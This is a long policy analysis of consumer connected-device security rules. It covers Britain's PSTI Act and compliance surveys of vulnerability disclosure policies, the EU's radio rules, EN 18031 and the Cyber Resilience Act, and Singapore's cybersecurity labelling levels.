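ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure* reports that critics of the British law complain it adopted only three of the code's thirteen guidelines. Two of these, on flaw reports and updates, became duties only to publish information. A camera can comply even if it sends video unencrypted and its maker leaves a known flaw unrepaired for years. Nothing in the law would have stopped the Mirai variant that exploited a software flaw in home routers.

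The case for starting with a few duties rests partly on cost. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport put the net cost to business at £21.8 million a year, which is small for a rule that covers nearly every connected product in British homes, but it could not estimate the benefits. An earlier assessment had included a figure for benefits. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently reviews such estimates, pointed to a lack of evidence that the rules would reduce attacks by the assumed amount. The department then replaced the figure with a calculation of how many incidents the law would have to prevent to pay for itself. When benefits are this uncertain, a government has good reason to begin with the cheapest duties. Requiring all thirteen guidelines would have cost more, with no better evidence of what they would achieve.

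A short list of duties also suits a wide range of products. A light bulb and a door lock can both have a contact address for reports of security flaws, but they need very different protection against tampering. And officials can enforce three clear duties with a small staff, if they choose to.

All this supports a short list as a first step, and the government presented it as one when it announced its "staged approach" in 2020. In 2023 the Regulatory Policy Committee described the baseline as "initially" based on the top three guidelines. InterTradeIreland's *Understanding the UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act* suggests that Britain may be planning to expand the law in phases, towards the European Union's more demanding rules. Britain has not yet taken a second step. Ministers have amended the regulations twice since they took effect, once to exempt vehicles and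 once to accept foreign labels, but neither amendment gave device makers a new security duty.

Change may come from outside the review. In its October 2026 budget the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches caused by insecure technology. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, reports that officials are likely to consider extending the PSTI Act as one option. He attributes the pledge to alarm over the cost of large attacks on businesses, such as the one on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025. The Mirai botnet prompted the first round of device rules in much the same way. If minimum standards rise mainly after disasters, a power to add requirements by regulation is useful because it lets ministers act quickly once there is political pressure, though it doesn't create that pressure.

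The low standard is a fault, but weak enforcement is a bigger one. Ten more duties would achieve little if three-quarters of products can break the existing three and their makers receive only a reminder. Stronger rules on updates, however, could help a good deal. The consumer group Which? wants the government to set a minimum support period for each type of product. Britain already makes companies publish the date support ends, so an official could easily check a five-year minimum for cameras by comparing two dates. A minimum would cost makers more than publishing a date does, because they would have to keep engineers on old products. The law would also need to require makers separately to release patches during those years, because a published date doesn't protect a camera whose maker never sends an update.

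## How many manufacturers complied

Of the three British duties, the one on flaw reporting is the easiest to check from outside, because anyone can see whether a company's website has a vulnerability disclosure policy. Copper Horse, a British security consultancy, has looked for these policies every year since 2018, in a series that the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, supports and publishes. The latest edition, *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Usage in Global Consumer IoT* by Panesar, Neve and colleagues (2026), covers 2025. David Rogers, a co-author, also worked on the British code, so he has some stake in the result, but Copper Horse publishes its full list of companies, which anyone can check.

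### Eight years of checking websites

The researchers built the sample in 2018 by listing large retailers around the world and recording who made the top ten connected devices at each. This gave 330 makers, according to Panesar, Neve and Rogers (2023) in the edition for 2022. Each year since, the researchers have dropped companies that closed or left the market, and in most years they have added the makers of new best-sellers. Each maker counts once, however many devices it sells.

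| Year | Makers checked | Share with a policy | Share of those policies that give timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 330 | 9.70% | – |
| 2019 | – | 13.30% | – |
| 2020 | 338 | 18.90% | 6% |
| 2021 | 315 | 21.60% | 31% |
| 2022 | 332 | 27.11% | 38% |
| 2023 | 446 | 23.99% | 39% |
| 2024 | 458 | 35.59% | 60% |
| 2025 | 491 | 40.53% | 68% |

The average pace of growth roughly doubled after 2023, from 4.3 to 8.3 percentage points a year. The earlier figure excludes 121 makers that the researchers added in 2023 when they widened their list of retailers. Only six of those makers had a policy, so adding them lowered the overall share that year. Among the companies carried over from 2022, the share rose as usual, to 31.08 percent (Panesar, Neve and Rogers, 2023). Including the added makers reduces average growth up to 2023 to 2.9 points a year, which makes the pace appear to have almost tripled.

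Most of the doubling came from an 11.6-point rise between 2023 and 2024, the year the British law took effect. The share rose by only 4.9 points in 2025.

Some of the 2025 rise came from changes in the sample. Thirty-five makers dropped out and 68 joined. Among those that stayed, 24 gained a policy and five lost one. Together with the totals, these counts imply that hardly any of the 35 that left had a policy. Removing them raises the share from 35.6 to 38.5 percent. New policies among the makers that stayed added another 4.7 points. The newcomers lowered the share by 2.7 points, because only 16 of the 68 (24 percent) had a policy, compared with 183 of the 423 that stayed (43 percent).

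Panesar and colleagues forecast that every maker will have a policy by about 2040. They probably fitted a straight line to the eight yearly shares, since such a line rises 4.1 points a year and reaches 100 percent at almost exactly that date. The date shifts considerably with the data and the period used. The edition for 2022 gave 2039, and the forecast slipped to 2045 after the researchers added the 121 weaker makers. Projecting from the 2025 share gives 2037 at the most recent year's pace, and 2032 or 2033 at the average pace since 2023.

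A straight-line forecast is also unsuitable because new companies keep entering the sample. Even if all 423 continuing makers had had a policy in 2025, the share of makers with one would have been only 89 percent, assuming no change among the newcomers. Full coverage requires makers to write a policy before their first product sells well, which they are unlikely to do unless a retailer or an official insists. On the other hand, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make a policy compulsory from December 2027, and Panesar and colleagues expect it to speed up adoption. The forecast is therefore a fair description of the past pace but not much use as a prediction.

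British law requires manufacturers to have both a vulnerability disclosure policy and timelines for replying to reports. Only 136 of the 491 manufacturers (27.7 percent) had both in 2025, up from 9.4 percent in 2023.

### Big shops and unknown sellers

The researchers also check the makers of devices that are popular at particular shops. The text of the 2025 edition swaps that year's European and American figures, so the figures below come from its shop-by-shop counts.

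| Makers with a policy at shops in | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 23 of 41 (56%) | 55 of 75 (73%) | 70 of 81 (86%) |
| Europe | 38 of 67 (57%) | 43 of 70 (61%) | 58 of 75 (77%) |
| United States | 22 of 58 (38%) | 29 of 64 (45%) | 35 of 45 (78%) |

In 2023, the share of manufacturers with a policy was about the same at British and European shops, but the British share was higher once Britain's law applied. Three shops were added to the British sample in 2024, but the share at the original three alone (Amazon UK, Currys and John Lewis) rose from 56 to 69 percent, while the share at European shops rose only five points. This is what one would expect if the law worked. However, the samples are tiny, and the difference between the two increases amounts to about four manufacturers. The same brand can also appear at several shops, so one company that writes a policy can raise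 several shops' scores.

The American figures are harder to explain, because the United States has no federal law that requires a policy. One explanation is spillover from foreign law. A policy is a web page, so a maker that publishes one for Britain has also published it for the United States. Schneier predicted a similar spillover for software improvements. Neve and Rogers (2024) found more than a dozen makers whose websites mentioned the British Act, including Linksys and Logitech, which sell worldwide.

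The other explanation is a change in sampling. The researchers recorded 29 makers at Walmart and 23 at Best Buy in 2024, but capped the sample at 15 per shop in 2025. Best Buy had 13 makers with a policy in both years, so its score rose from 57 to 87 percent only because the sample shrank. A shorter list of best-sellers tends to leave out obscure brands. Target, whose sample grew from 12 makers to 15, improved only from 67 to 73 percent. Walmart's rise, from 8 of 29 to 11 of 15, must be partly real because the number of makers with a policy increased while the sample nearly halved. The British shops had the cap of 15 in both years, so their rise is easier to trust.

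A separate American survey helps decide between the two explanations because it followed the same 75 makers of smart home devices. Consumer Reports' *Who Ya' Gonna Call?* (2024) found a dedicated security contact at 72 percent of them. Its follow-up a year later, *More Smart Home Companies Want to Hear from Security Researchers* (2025), found one at 87 percent. But the number of companies with a formal policy was 51 in both years. If foreign law had pushed many American sellers to write policies during that year, some of these 75 should have done so. Several of the companies that added a contact said they did so after Consumer Reports published its first results.

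Most of the American jump in 2025 was therefore probably due to sampling. Spillover from the British law may well have happened earlier, since Consumer Reports published its first round after the law took effect and two-thirds of the makers in it already had a policy. The European rise looks more likely to be real, because the number of makers with a policy at the French shop Cdiscount and the Italian shop ePrice doubled from 6 to 12, while the samples grew by only three or four.

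In 2025 all 15 makers sampled at each of Argos, Currys and John Lewis had a policy, but only 9 of 15 at Amazon UK did. Well-known brands were also more likely than the rest to have one in the main sample. Seven of eight television makers had a policy, compared with 13 of 51 lighting makers and only 30 of 91 companies that mainly sell home security products, such as cameras.

Below them are sellers that hardly exist as companies. On Walmart's website, Panesar and colleagues found a vehicle tracker with no brand name and a connected device from a brand whose website sold trousers. A researcher who found a flaw in either product would have no one to report it to, and a regulator could fine only the retailer.

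The sample misses many such sellers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which now runs British policy on connected devices, had researchers map the market in early 2024. They identified 394 makers but couldn't cover the online marketplaces, where a thorough search for six types of product found an average of 25 more products per type (DSIT, *Technical report*, 2024). So 40 percent is probably too high as a share of all makers, and probably too low as a share of devices sold, because the big brands sell far more. For example, if the 40 percent of makers with a policy sold 90 percent of cameras, then 90 percent of camera buyers would have a maker that accepts flaw reports. Nobody has published the sales figures needed to calculate the difference between the two shares.

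Makers of devices for businesses are much more likely than consumer manufacturers to have a vulnerability disclosure policy. Copper Horse found one at 44 of 48 companies in 2025, up from 35 of 49 in 2021, although the PSTI Act covers only consumer products. Pressure from business buyers may explain this. But the researchers compiled this list from various sources, and many of the companies on it are large, old brands, which tend to have policies in the consumer market too.

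### What makers said and what testers found

The website checks cover only one of Britain's three duties. Evidence on the other two comes from a telephone survey for DSIT between January and March 2024, just before the law took effect. The interviewers hoped to speak to up to 150 manufacturers. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) reports that they reached 33 of the 394, seven of them through people the research team had worked with before. Some companies refused because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply, so the 33 are likely to be more compliant than average.

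Many manufacturers still weren't ready. Fifty-eight percent said all their products already met the requirement on flaw reporting, 52 percent said the same for passwords, and 27 percent for publishing an update period. Publishing an update period was difficult partly because manufacturers depend on suppliers, who may not guarantee support for a component through a specific date. Some manufacturers had also misunderstood the rule. One said it intended to service its products indefinitely and so had "no exact end date".

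Because they had so few interviews, the researchers also checked the websites of 70 manufacturers. They found that 26 percent fully complied on flaw reporting, less than half the share in the telephone survey, and 9 percent fully complied on update periods. The samples differ, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone lied on the telephone, but it gives a rough idea of how much a survey of willing companies can overstate an industry's compliance.

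The 33 makers also reported on the ten headings of the European Standard that British law leaves out, and they were most confident about the vaguest ones. Eighty-five percent said that all their products were easy to install and maintain, and 73 percent said that all were resilient to outages. Only 48 percent said that they stored passwords and keys securely on all of them. Self-reports are most reliable when the requirement is exact, because a maker can more easily be wrong about whether its product is simple to use than about whether it has published a date.

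There is also some evidence that retailers press manufacturers to comply, even without fines. Distributors or retailers had already asked 23 of the 33 about compliance. This fits the perfect scores at the big British chains and the lower scores on marketplaces.

Product tests found much lower compliance than the website checks. Vigilance Security Magazine reported that SafeShark, a company that sells compliance testing, examined 124 products in the week the law took effect and found that 92 (74 percent) failed. Only 41 percent of the makers' websites had information on reporting flaws, and only a quarter of product pages gave a support date. The regulator, OPSS, found failures at about the same rate in its first year, which supports SafeShark's figure even though the company gains from alarming manufacturers.

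These results are compatible with the higher scores at British shops, because most products can be illegal even when many are covered by a policy. A product breaks the law if it fails any one of the three duties, and a policy without timelines counts as a failure. If 70 percent of products met each duty, and failures were independent, only 34 percent would meet all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The true figure would be somewhat higher, since careless manufacturers tend to fail several duties at once.

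### What a policy leaves out

The case for counting policies is that a missing one suggests poor security elsewhere. Panesar and colleagues treat missing policies as "insecurity canaries" because a company that won't put up a web page probably hasn't done the more expensive security work either. A missing contact also does direct harm. In 2024 Consumer Reports found several flaws in a video doorbell from the Chinese company Eken and couldn't find anywhere to report them, so it wrote to the general support addresses. Eken replied only after Consumer Reports had published an article about the flaws. It said the emails must have gone to spam, and then fixed the flaws.

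The opposite inference, from a policy to a secure device, is much weaker. Xiongmai, the firm that recalled cameras after the Mirai attacks, now has a policy with timelines and passes both parts of Copper Horse's test. This is an improvement because a tester can now reach the company. But Copper Horse doesn't examine the devices themselves, so a buyer can't tell from the result whether the next camera has a guessable password.

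Some policies don't even give people a working way to make contact. The kitchen brand Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the address led to an error page. Casio's page for reporting flaws named the British Act, but outsiders couldn't open the form because Casio had set the permissions wrongly. Neve and Rogers still had to count this as a pass. Qardio, which made blood pressure monitors, also passes in the 2025 sample, although it had stopped shipping products in the second half of 2024 and has since closed.

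Even when the contact works, the company may be slow to respond. HackerOne, a firm that handles flaw reports for other companies, publishes how often each client responds within the times HackerOne recommends. In 2025, the exercise bike maker Peloton did so 11 percent of the time and the barbecue maker Weber 33 percent. Both have policies with timelines. Some of the reports they received may have concerned difficult hardware faults, but a company can acknowledge any report within minutes.

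Compliance is even worse for old products. For *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026), researchers looked for serious flaws in phone apps that control connected devices, and emailed the developers of 14,635 of them. They got 135 replies, about 1 percent, and 11 developers said they were working on fixes. Replies were harder to get because almost nine in ten of the apps were no longer in the app store and the emails went to general addresses. But the devices may still be in people's homes, and an email address is about the only way left to reach their makers.

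The law has made having a policy a weaker sign that a company cares about security. Before 2024, a company usually wrote one because somebody there cared about security. Panesar and colleagues noticed that many recent adopters keep theirs in the legal section of the website, or on pages that can be found only through a search engine. These companies' policies may show only an effort to comply with the law.

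### Law or trend

Uptake was already rising before any country required a policy, so the law can't explain the whole increase. If the share had grown from its 2023 level at the older sample's pace of 4.3 points a year, it would have reached about 28 percent in 2024. The actual figure was 7 points higher, or about 33 manufacturers. That difference is a crude estimate of the British law's effect in its first year, and it is probably too high, because some weak companies left the sample and others were preparing for European rules.

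The details of the policies are better evidence of the law's effect than the total number of policies. British law requires timelines, and the share of policies that gave them barely changed between 2022 and 2023, then rose from 39 to 60 percent in 2024. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, are a useful comparison because no law requires them. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of makers offering a bounty rose from 29 to 44, while the number giving timelines rose from 42 to 136, so makers did what the law required and little more. The share of policies with timelines had also risen from 6 percent in 2020 to 31 percent in 2021, when no law required timelines. ETSI had made them a requirement of its voluntary standard in between, so the standard may have had some influence too.

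The regional differences are consistent with this. The share of European makers with a policy rose by 21 points from 2023 to 2024, compared with about 9 points for both North American and Asian makers. European makers are presumably the most likely to sell in Britain. They are also the most likely to have been preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act, so the comparison can't rule that out as a cause of their larger increase.

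A better test would follow a fixed group of makers from before 2024, divided into those that sell in Britain and those that don't. If the law mattered, the share of makers with a policy should have risen more in the first group than in the second around April 2024. Archived copies of the websites would show the month each policy appeared. Spillover would be small, because a maker with no British customers has no reason to write a page for them. Most of the material already exists, since Copper Horse's lists are public and DSIT's researchers have removed the companies that don't sell to Britain from the 2023 list.

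To find out whether the password rule worked, somebody would have to buy a random selection of devices each year, including from marketplaces, and try to log in. Looking at websites isn't enough. Britain has no such data from before the law and can no longer collect it. The European Union could still collect its own before December 2027.

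## The European Union's separate route

Britain took three duties from the device baseline and made them law. The European Union instead wrote broader duties of its own and ordered new standards to explain them. Its first rules have covered wireless devices since August 2025, and a much wider law will apply in full from 11 December 2027.

### How a standard gets legal force

EU product law divides the work between legislators and engineers. Legislators set essential requirements, which are goals stated in general terms. The first requirement in the Cyber Resilience Act, as reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, is that products must have "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", which is too general to give an engineer designing a camera much guidance.

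The European Commission, the EU's executive, therefore asks three standards bodies, ETSI, CEN and CENELEC, to write the detail. A European Standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. The Commission checks the finished text against its request and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. From that day, products that meet the standard have a presumption of conformity, which means that officials presume they meet the essential requirements the standard covers.

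Suppose a German official thinks a camera's update system is weak. If the maker followed a cited standard, it can show its test results, and the official has to explain what is wrong with the camera despite those results. Otherwise, the maker has to argue from scratch that its design is "appropriate". Harmonised standards are voluntary, but following one is usually easier than making that argument, and for some products it also spares the maker the cost of an outside assessment.

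### The radio rules and the skipped password

The EU's first binding security rules for home devices came through the Radio Equipment Directive, a 2014 law on products that send or receive radio signals. It covers a camera with Wi-Fi but not one with only a network cable. Some of the Directive's requirements apply only if the Commission activates them for particular types of equipment, and in 2022 it published a regulation activating three. These concern harm to networks, personal data and privacy, and fraud (Product Compliance Institute, *Cybersecurity*, 2025). The regulation was due to apply from August 2024, but the Commission postponed it to 1 August 2025 to give the standards bodies more time.

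ETSI already had a standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, when the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for new standards in 2022. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18031, whose three parts match the three requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) cites EN 18031 and mentions the request, but doesn't explain why the existing standard was not sufficient.

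The texts suggest likely reasons for the EU's separate route. ETSI wrote for consumer products, while the radio rules also cover internet-connected equipment for businesses. None of ETSI's thirteen headings deals with payments, so a manufacturer would struggle to use them to show that a device protects against fraud. More than half of ETSI's provisions are only recommendations. ETSI also left the tests to a separate document, with wording that laboratories can interpret differently. Such differences are tolerable in a voluntary standard, but when a standard gives a presumption of conformity, a laboratory's interpretation can decide whether a manufacturer gets that legal advantage. EN 18031 puts assessment criteria next to each requirement.

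These reasons support revising ETSI's standard as much as replacing it. The Commission could have asked for tighter wording, built-in tests and a chapter on payments. The result would still have been a new text, but manufacturers and laboratories would already have known most of it.

The Commission wasn't fully satisfied with EN 18031 either. In January 2025 it cited all three parts with restrictions, which remove the presumption of conformity in certain cases. The restriction most relevant to a home camera concerns passwords.

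EN 18031 permits a device that lets its user go without a password. For example, a maker might stop shipping its camera with the password "admin" and have its phone app ask each new owner to choose one, but include a "skip" button that leaves the camera with no password. The European Commission decided that such a camera would not properly address the risk of strangers getting in, so the presumption of conformity doesn't apply if users can skip the password.

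A maker can still legally sell the camera with the skip button, but doing so costs more. Under the Directive, a maker can assess its own product against these requirements only if it fully applies a cited standard. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. IB-Lenhardt's *EU Cybersecurity Harmonization (With Restrictions)*, a note from a compliance firm, advises makers to consult a notified body if a restriction affects their device. Removing the button costs almost nothing, so most makers will presumably remove it, and the restriction works much like a ban.

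ETSI's password rule would probably have needed a similar restriction, since it applies only to devices that use passwords.

Two other restrictions affect fewer products. Makers of toys and childcare devices lose the presumption if their products don't let a parent or guardian control access. For devices that handle money, the Commission found that none of the listed methods for securing updates, such as digital signatures, is enough by itself. It removed the presumption from that part of the standard entirely, so makers of these devices can't regain it by changing the design.

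Makers had only six months between the citation of EN 18031 and the start of the rules. Sending the standard back for revision would have used up most of that time, while citing it with restrictions at least gave most makers a standard they could use. The rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a company selling Wi-Fi cameras throughout the United Kingdom has to comply with both the British law and the European rules.

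EN 18031 will serve as a legal benchmark only briefly. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) repeals the radio rules from 11 December 2027, when the wider law replaces them. By then, the radio rules will have applied for two years and four months.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The replacement is the Cyber Resilience Act, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024). It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is sold in the EU, whether to businesses or households. It exempts open-source software that its developers don't make money from, and some products with their own security rules, such as cars and medical devices.

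The Act also covers online services that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer is responsible for them. For example, the server that stores a camera's recordings counts as part of the product. This closes a large gap in ETSI's standard, which leaves servers out.

*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Stanislavova, 2026) summarises the Act's main duties. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, and its default settings must be secure. The maker must track its software components, fix flaws without delay and supply free security updates, in most cases for at least five years. British law sets no minimum period for security updates and doesn't require makers to release any.

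How a maker proves compliance depends on the product's risk class.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses the product |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most products, such as a smart light bulb | The maker |
| Important, class I | Security cameras, smart door locks, baby monitors, connected toys, routers, browsers | The maker, if it applies a cited standard or an equivalent EU specification or certificate; otherwise a notified body |
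| Important, class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant chips | An outside body |
| Critical | Smart cards, smart meter gateways | An outside body, with an EU certificate if the Commission requires one |

Several familiar home devices, such as smart door locks and baby monitors, are in class I because a hacked one can do more damage than a hacked light bulb. Whether their makers need to hire an outside assessor depends on whether a cited standard is available.

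The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €250 million, while Britain's 4 percent would allow about €400 million. National authorities in the EU can also take a product off the market.

### What late standards cost a manufacturer

In February 2025 the Commission asked the three standards bodies for 41 standards under the Act. Of these, 15 apply to products in general and 26 to particular kinds of product. One of the 26 covers door locks, security cameras, baby monitors and alarms.

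The product standards were originally due by 30 October 2026. In July the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request amending Commission Implementing Decision C(2025)618* (2026) proposed a two-month extension because of "procedural and technical complexities". According to IBF Solutions' *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, a decision of 10 November extended the deadline by three months instead, so the standards are now due around the end of January 2027. Thirteen of the general standards, on matters such as secure default settings and protection against unauthorised access, aren't due until 30 October 2027, six weeks before manufacturers have to comply.

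ETSI has made the most visible progress on the product standards. In August 2026, it put 17 drafts out for approval (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). They cover products such as browsers, password managers, operating systems and routers. According to ERP Today's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the approval procedure was due to end between mid-September and mid-November, depending on the draft.

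The first finished standard came out on 18 November and sets out general principles for managing security over a product's life. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* called it "both a signal and a tool" for businesses. But IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has no plans to cite it in the Official Journal. Without that citation, the standard offers makers sensible advice but no presumption of conformity. Of the general standards, only the one on handling vulnerabilities is currently expected to be cited.

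No standard had been cited under the Act by 30 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Commission's Draft Amendment Pushes the CRA's 2026 Harmonised-Standard Deadlines Back* (2026), and that still appears to be true in early December.

The delay mostly creates uncertainty for light bulb makers. They can assess their own products either way, but they have to work out for themselves what an "appropriate" level of security is. The delay can cost door lock makers more, because they must go to a notified body if no suitable standard has been cited and no equivalent specification or certificate exists.

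Suppose the standards bodies deliver the door lock standard at the end of January 2027, and the Commission takes six months to assess and cite it. The maker then has a little over four months to test its locks against the final text, change whatever fails and write the documentation. If the citation is delayed further, or comes with a restriction that affects the lock, the maker needs an outside assessment at the same time as many of its competitors. Late standards are hardest on small firms, which must spread the cost of that assessment over fewer sales. If it costs €20,000, a company that sells 100,000 locks pays 20 cents for each, while one that sells 1,000 pays €20, which could easily be its whole profit on each lock.

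There may also be a queue for notified bodies, because member states began designating the authorities that approve them for this work only in June 2026. Stanislavova reports that the Commission aimed to have enough bodies in place by 11 December 2026.

The Commission could postpone the radio rules alone because it had set their starting date. The Act's date is in legislation, so moving it would require the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states. A cautious maker should assume that the date will hold and start preparing from the drafts. The general standards reuse much of EN 18031, so a company that prepared properly for the radio rules has already done some of the work.

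### The first months of reporting

The Act's reporting rules are already in force. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. The rules cover old products as well as new ones, but makers don't have to report exploitation they knew about before that date.

*How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, gives the deadlines. A maker that learns a botnet is using a flaw in its cameras must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification, with a first assessment, within 72 hours of learning of it. Once a patch is available, the maker has 14 days to send a final report. For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the fuller notification. The maker sends everything through a single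 online platform, which passes it to ENISA and to the national response teams in countries where the camera is on sale.

Such a system would have been useful in November 2016, when the Mirai variant was spreading through a flaw in home routers. British law has no equivalent and does not require makers to tell the government that criminals are using their products.

The preparations were rushed. The Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on 27 July, less than seven weeks before the duty began (Jones Day, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). The reporting platform was still unavailable on 3 September (Brombach, *CRA Reporting*, 2026) but was running by 14 September (Markovic, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026).

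Neither ENISA nor the Commission appears to have published the number of reports received since then, so it is hard to tell how reporting has gone. Even a published number would be hard to interpret, because a low one could mean that attackers are exploiting few products or that few manufacturers know about the duty to report.

The duty is also limited because the clock starts only when the maker becomes aware of the problem. About 60 percent of the makers in Copper Horse's 2025 sample had no vulnerability disclosure policy, so outsiders had no clear way to report flaws to them. Until the Act makes a policy compulsory in December 2027, a company that avoids hearing about flaws will have fewer reports to write. ENISA could usefully publish how many makers have filed reports and how many of those reports began with a tip from outside.

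### One law for a large market

The best argument for the EU's approach is that a maker gets one set of product rules for 27 countries, which a European Standard alone could not have provided. The European Parliament and Council complained of a "legislative patchwork" and barred member states from adding their own security requirements for products that comply with the Act. Member states can still set stricter rules for what their public bodies buy, and can restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons, such as distrust of a foreign government.

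Because member states can't add to the Act's requirements, it sets a maximum as well as a minimum. If its rules on, say, password guessing turn out to be too weak, Germany can't require more of cameras sold in its shops. The tradeoff seems fair, since the Act requires much more than any national law on home devices had, and a maker is more likely to redesign a camera for the whole EU than for one country.

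Enforcement will be less uniform than the rules themselves, because each country has its own market surveillance authority and the Commission's guidance doesn't bind these authorities. Britain has issued reminders for two years without publishing a fine, which suggests that how authorities enforce the rules matters a great deal.

The main objection is that the EU set aside ETSI's standard, a baseline already in wide use. Several governments, two of them in the EU, had built on it. A company that had its camera tested against ETSI's standard in 2021 needed a new assessment against EN 18031 by August 2025, and will need another against the Act's requirements by December 2027. It still needs a statement of compliance with the British rules to sell the camera in Britain.

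The objection holds for paperwork but is weaker for engineering. The standards for the Act cover authentication, encryption, updates and default settings, much as ETSI's standard does, so a camera properly designed for the old baseline shouldn't need to be redesigned. A voluntary standard, however widely used, could not have made the seller of a £30 camera supply patches for five years.

The EU was right to pass a binding law that goes well beyond the baseline, but it was a mistake to order a separate standard for the radio rules. That standard, EN 18031, took more than two years to arrive and will lose its legal role in 2027. It also needed a correction on passwords, the subject of the old baseline's first heading. The EU could have used an extended version of ETSI's standard for the radio rules and then as the basis for the new law, which would have given manufacturers one text to follow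 instead of three.

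## Voluntary security labels

British and European law is meant to keep insecure devices off the market, whereas a voluntary label allows their sale but helps buyers identify the more secure ones. Finland, Singapore, Germany and Japan have security labels for home devices, and the United States has been preparing one since 2023. Britain considered a label but dropped the idea.

### How a label is supposed to pay for itself

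The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, proposed the American label in 2023. It expected the label to help consumers compare devices and steer them towards secure ones. It also expected manufacturers to raise their standards to meet the resulting demand, and retailers to promote secure products.

In the earlier example of two £30 cameras, the careful maker earned £9 per camera and the careless one £10, because buyers couldn't recognise protection that was worth £3 to them. With a label that buyers trust, the careful maker can charge £32, which earns it £11 per camera and leaves each buyer £1 better off.

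A voluntary security label helps buyers identify secure cameras only if insecure ones can't easily get it. If a maker can get the label by lying on a form, both kinds of camera will soon carry it, and buyers will again be unable to tell them apart.

Enough buyers also have to look for the label. Suppose both makers charge £30, and buyers who ignore the label split evenly between them. If one buyer in ten looks for the label, the careful maker sells 55 of every 100 cameras and makes a profit of £495, compared with £500 from selling 50 less secure cameras. To match that £500, it needs one buyer in nine to look for the label, even before the cost of the label itself.

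Much of that cost is fixed, so small firms have the hardest time, as they do with outside assessments in the EU.

A label could in theory become nearly compulsory without a law. The best makers apply first. The next best then apply so that buyers don't lump them in with the worst, and so on down the market, until buyers treat a missing label as a warning. But this depends on the label being cheap to get and well known. While only a few products have one, buyers can't tell whether a camera without a label is dangerous or its maker has never heard of the scheme.

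Nextgov's *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026) compares the planned American label with Energy Star, the US mark for efficient appliances. The comparison makes the security label look better than it is, because a buyer can see an efficient fridge's savings on her monthly electricity bill but can't see the attacks that a secure camera prevents. Much of the benefit of a secure camera also goes to strangers.

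### What Singapore's four levels test

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in October 2020. The label shows one to four stars. CSA's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT Publication No. 2 Scheme Specifications* (2025) sets out the rules, and its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025) lists the fees in Singapore dollars.

| Level | What the maker must do | What the laboratory does | Application fee |
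|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meet the baseline's first three headings: passwords, flaw reports and updates | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | $57 |
| 2 | Meet every mandatory requirement of the 2020 European Standard | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | $142 |
| 3 | Also meet eight requirements on how it develops and maintains the product | Also scans the software for known flaws and malware | $633 |
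| 4 | Also supply devices for the laboratory to attack | Also tries to break in | $2,347 |

At Levels 1 and 2, the laboratory does not have to examine the camera itself. It reads the maker's descriptions, screenshots and process charts and gives a verdict on each requirement, which CSA then reviews. Until April 2025, makers could apply at these levels without a laboratory. CSA can take action if it later discovers a false declaration.

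At Level 3 the laboratory runs automated tools over the camera's built-in software and its phone app. The work takes about three to five working days, including the report. The tools look for common programming errors, third-party components with published flaws, and secrets such as passwords written into the code. They produce many false alarms, so the laboratory and the maker go through the results together. The maker must fix any flaw that attackers could easily exploit, or explain to CSA why an exception is justified.

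At Level 4, testers attack the camera without inside knowledge of its design. They have up to 15 working days and must spend at least four of them on attacks they devise themselves, beyond a standard list. They flood the camera with random data to make it malfunction, and try to crack any encrypted passwords they find. CSA keeps one of the cameras so it can investigate if someone later reports a flaw. A pass means the testers found no critical or significant vulnerability, and CSA claims only that such a product should resist a basic attacker.

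Level 4 is also the first level at which the laboratory must confirm that the camera has the protections its maker declared. At the three lower levels, CSA largely takes the maker's word for whether each camera has its own password. The stars therefore partly reflect how thoroughly a camera was checked, though a shopper probably reads them simply as a scale of security. An excellent camera whose maker applied only for Level 1 has one star, the same as a camera that barely meets the Level 1 requirements.

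The fees are too small to deter many makers. Spread over 10,000 cameras, the Level 4 fee is 23 cents each, though makers must also pay the laboratory, which probably charges more. CSA waived its fees for the first year, and in 2025 it cut them for every level except the lowest.

### Routers and everything else

Most early labels were at Level 1, the minimum. The Atlantic Council (2022), an American think tank, counted 176 labels by July 2022. Of these, 148 (84 percent) were at Level 1, 16 at Level 2 and 10 at Level 4, which leaves two at Level 3.

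Many of these makers may have been required to take part. Singapore requires every home router on sale to meet Level 1, while the scheme is voluntary for other devices. CSA described this in a presentation as a "mix of soft & hard lever".

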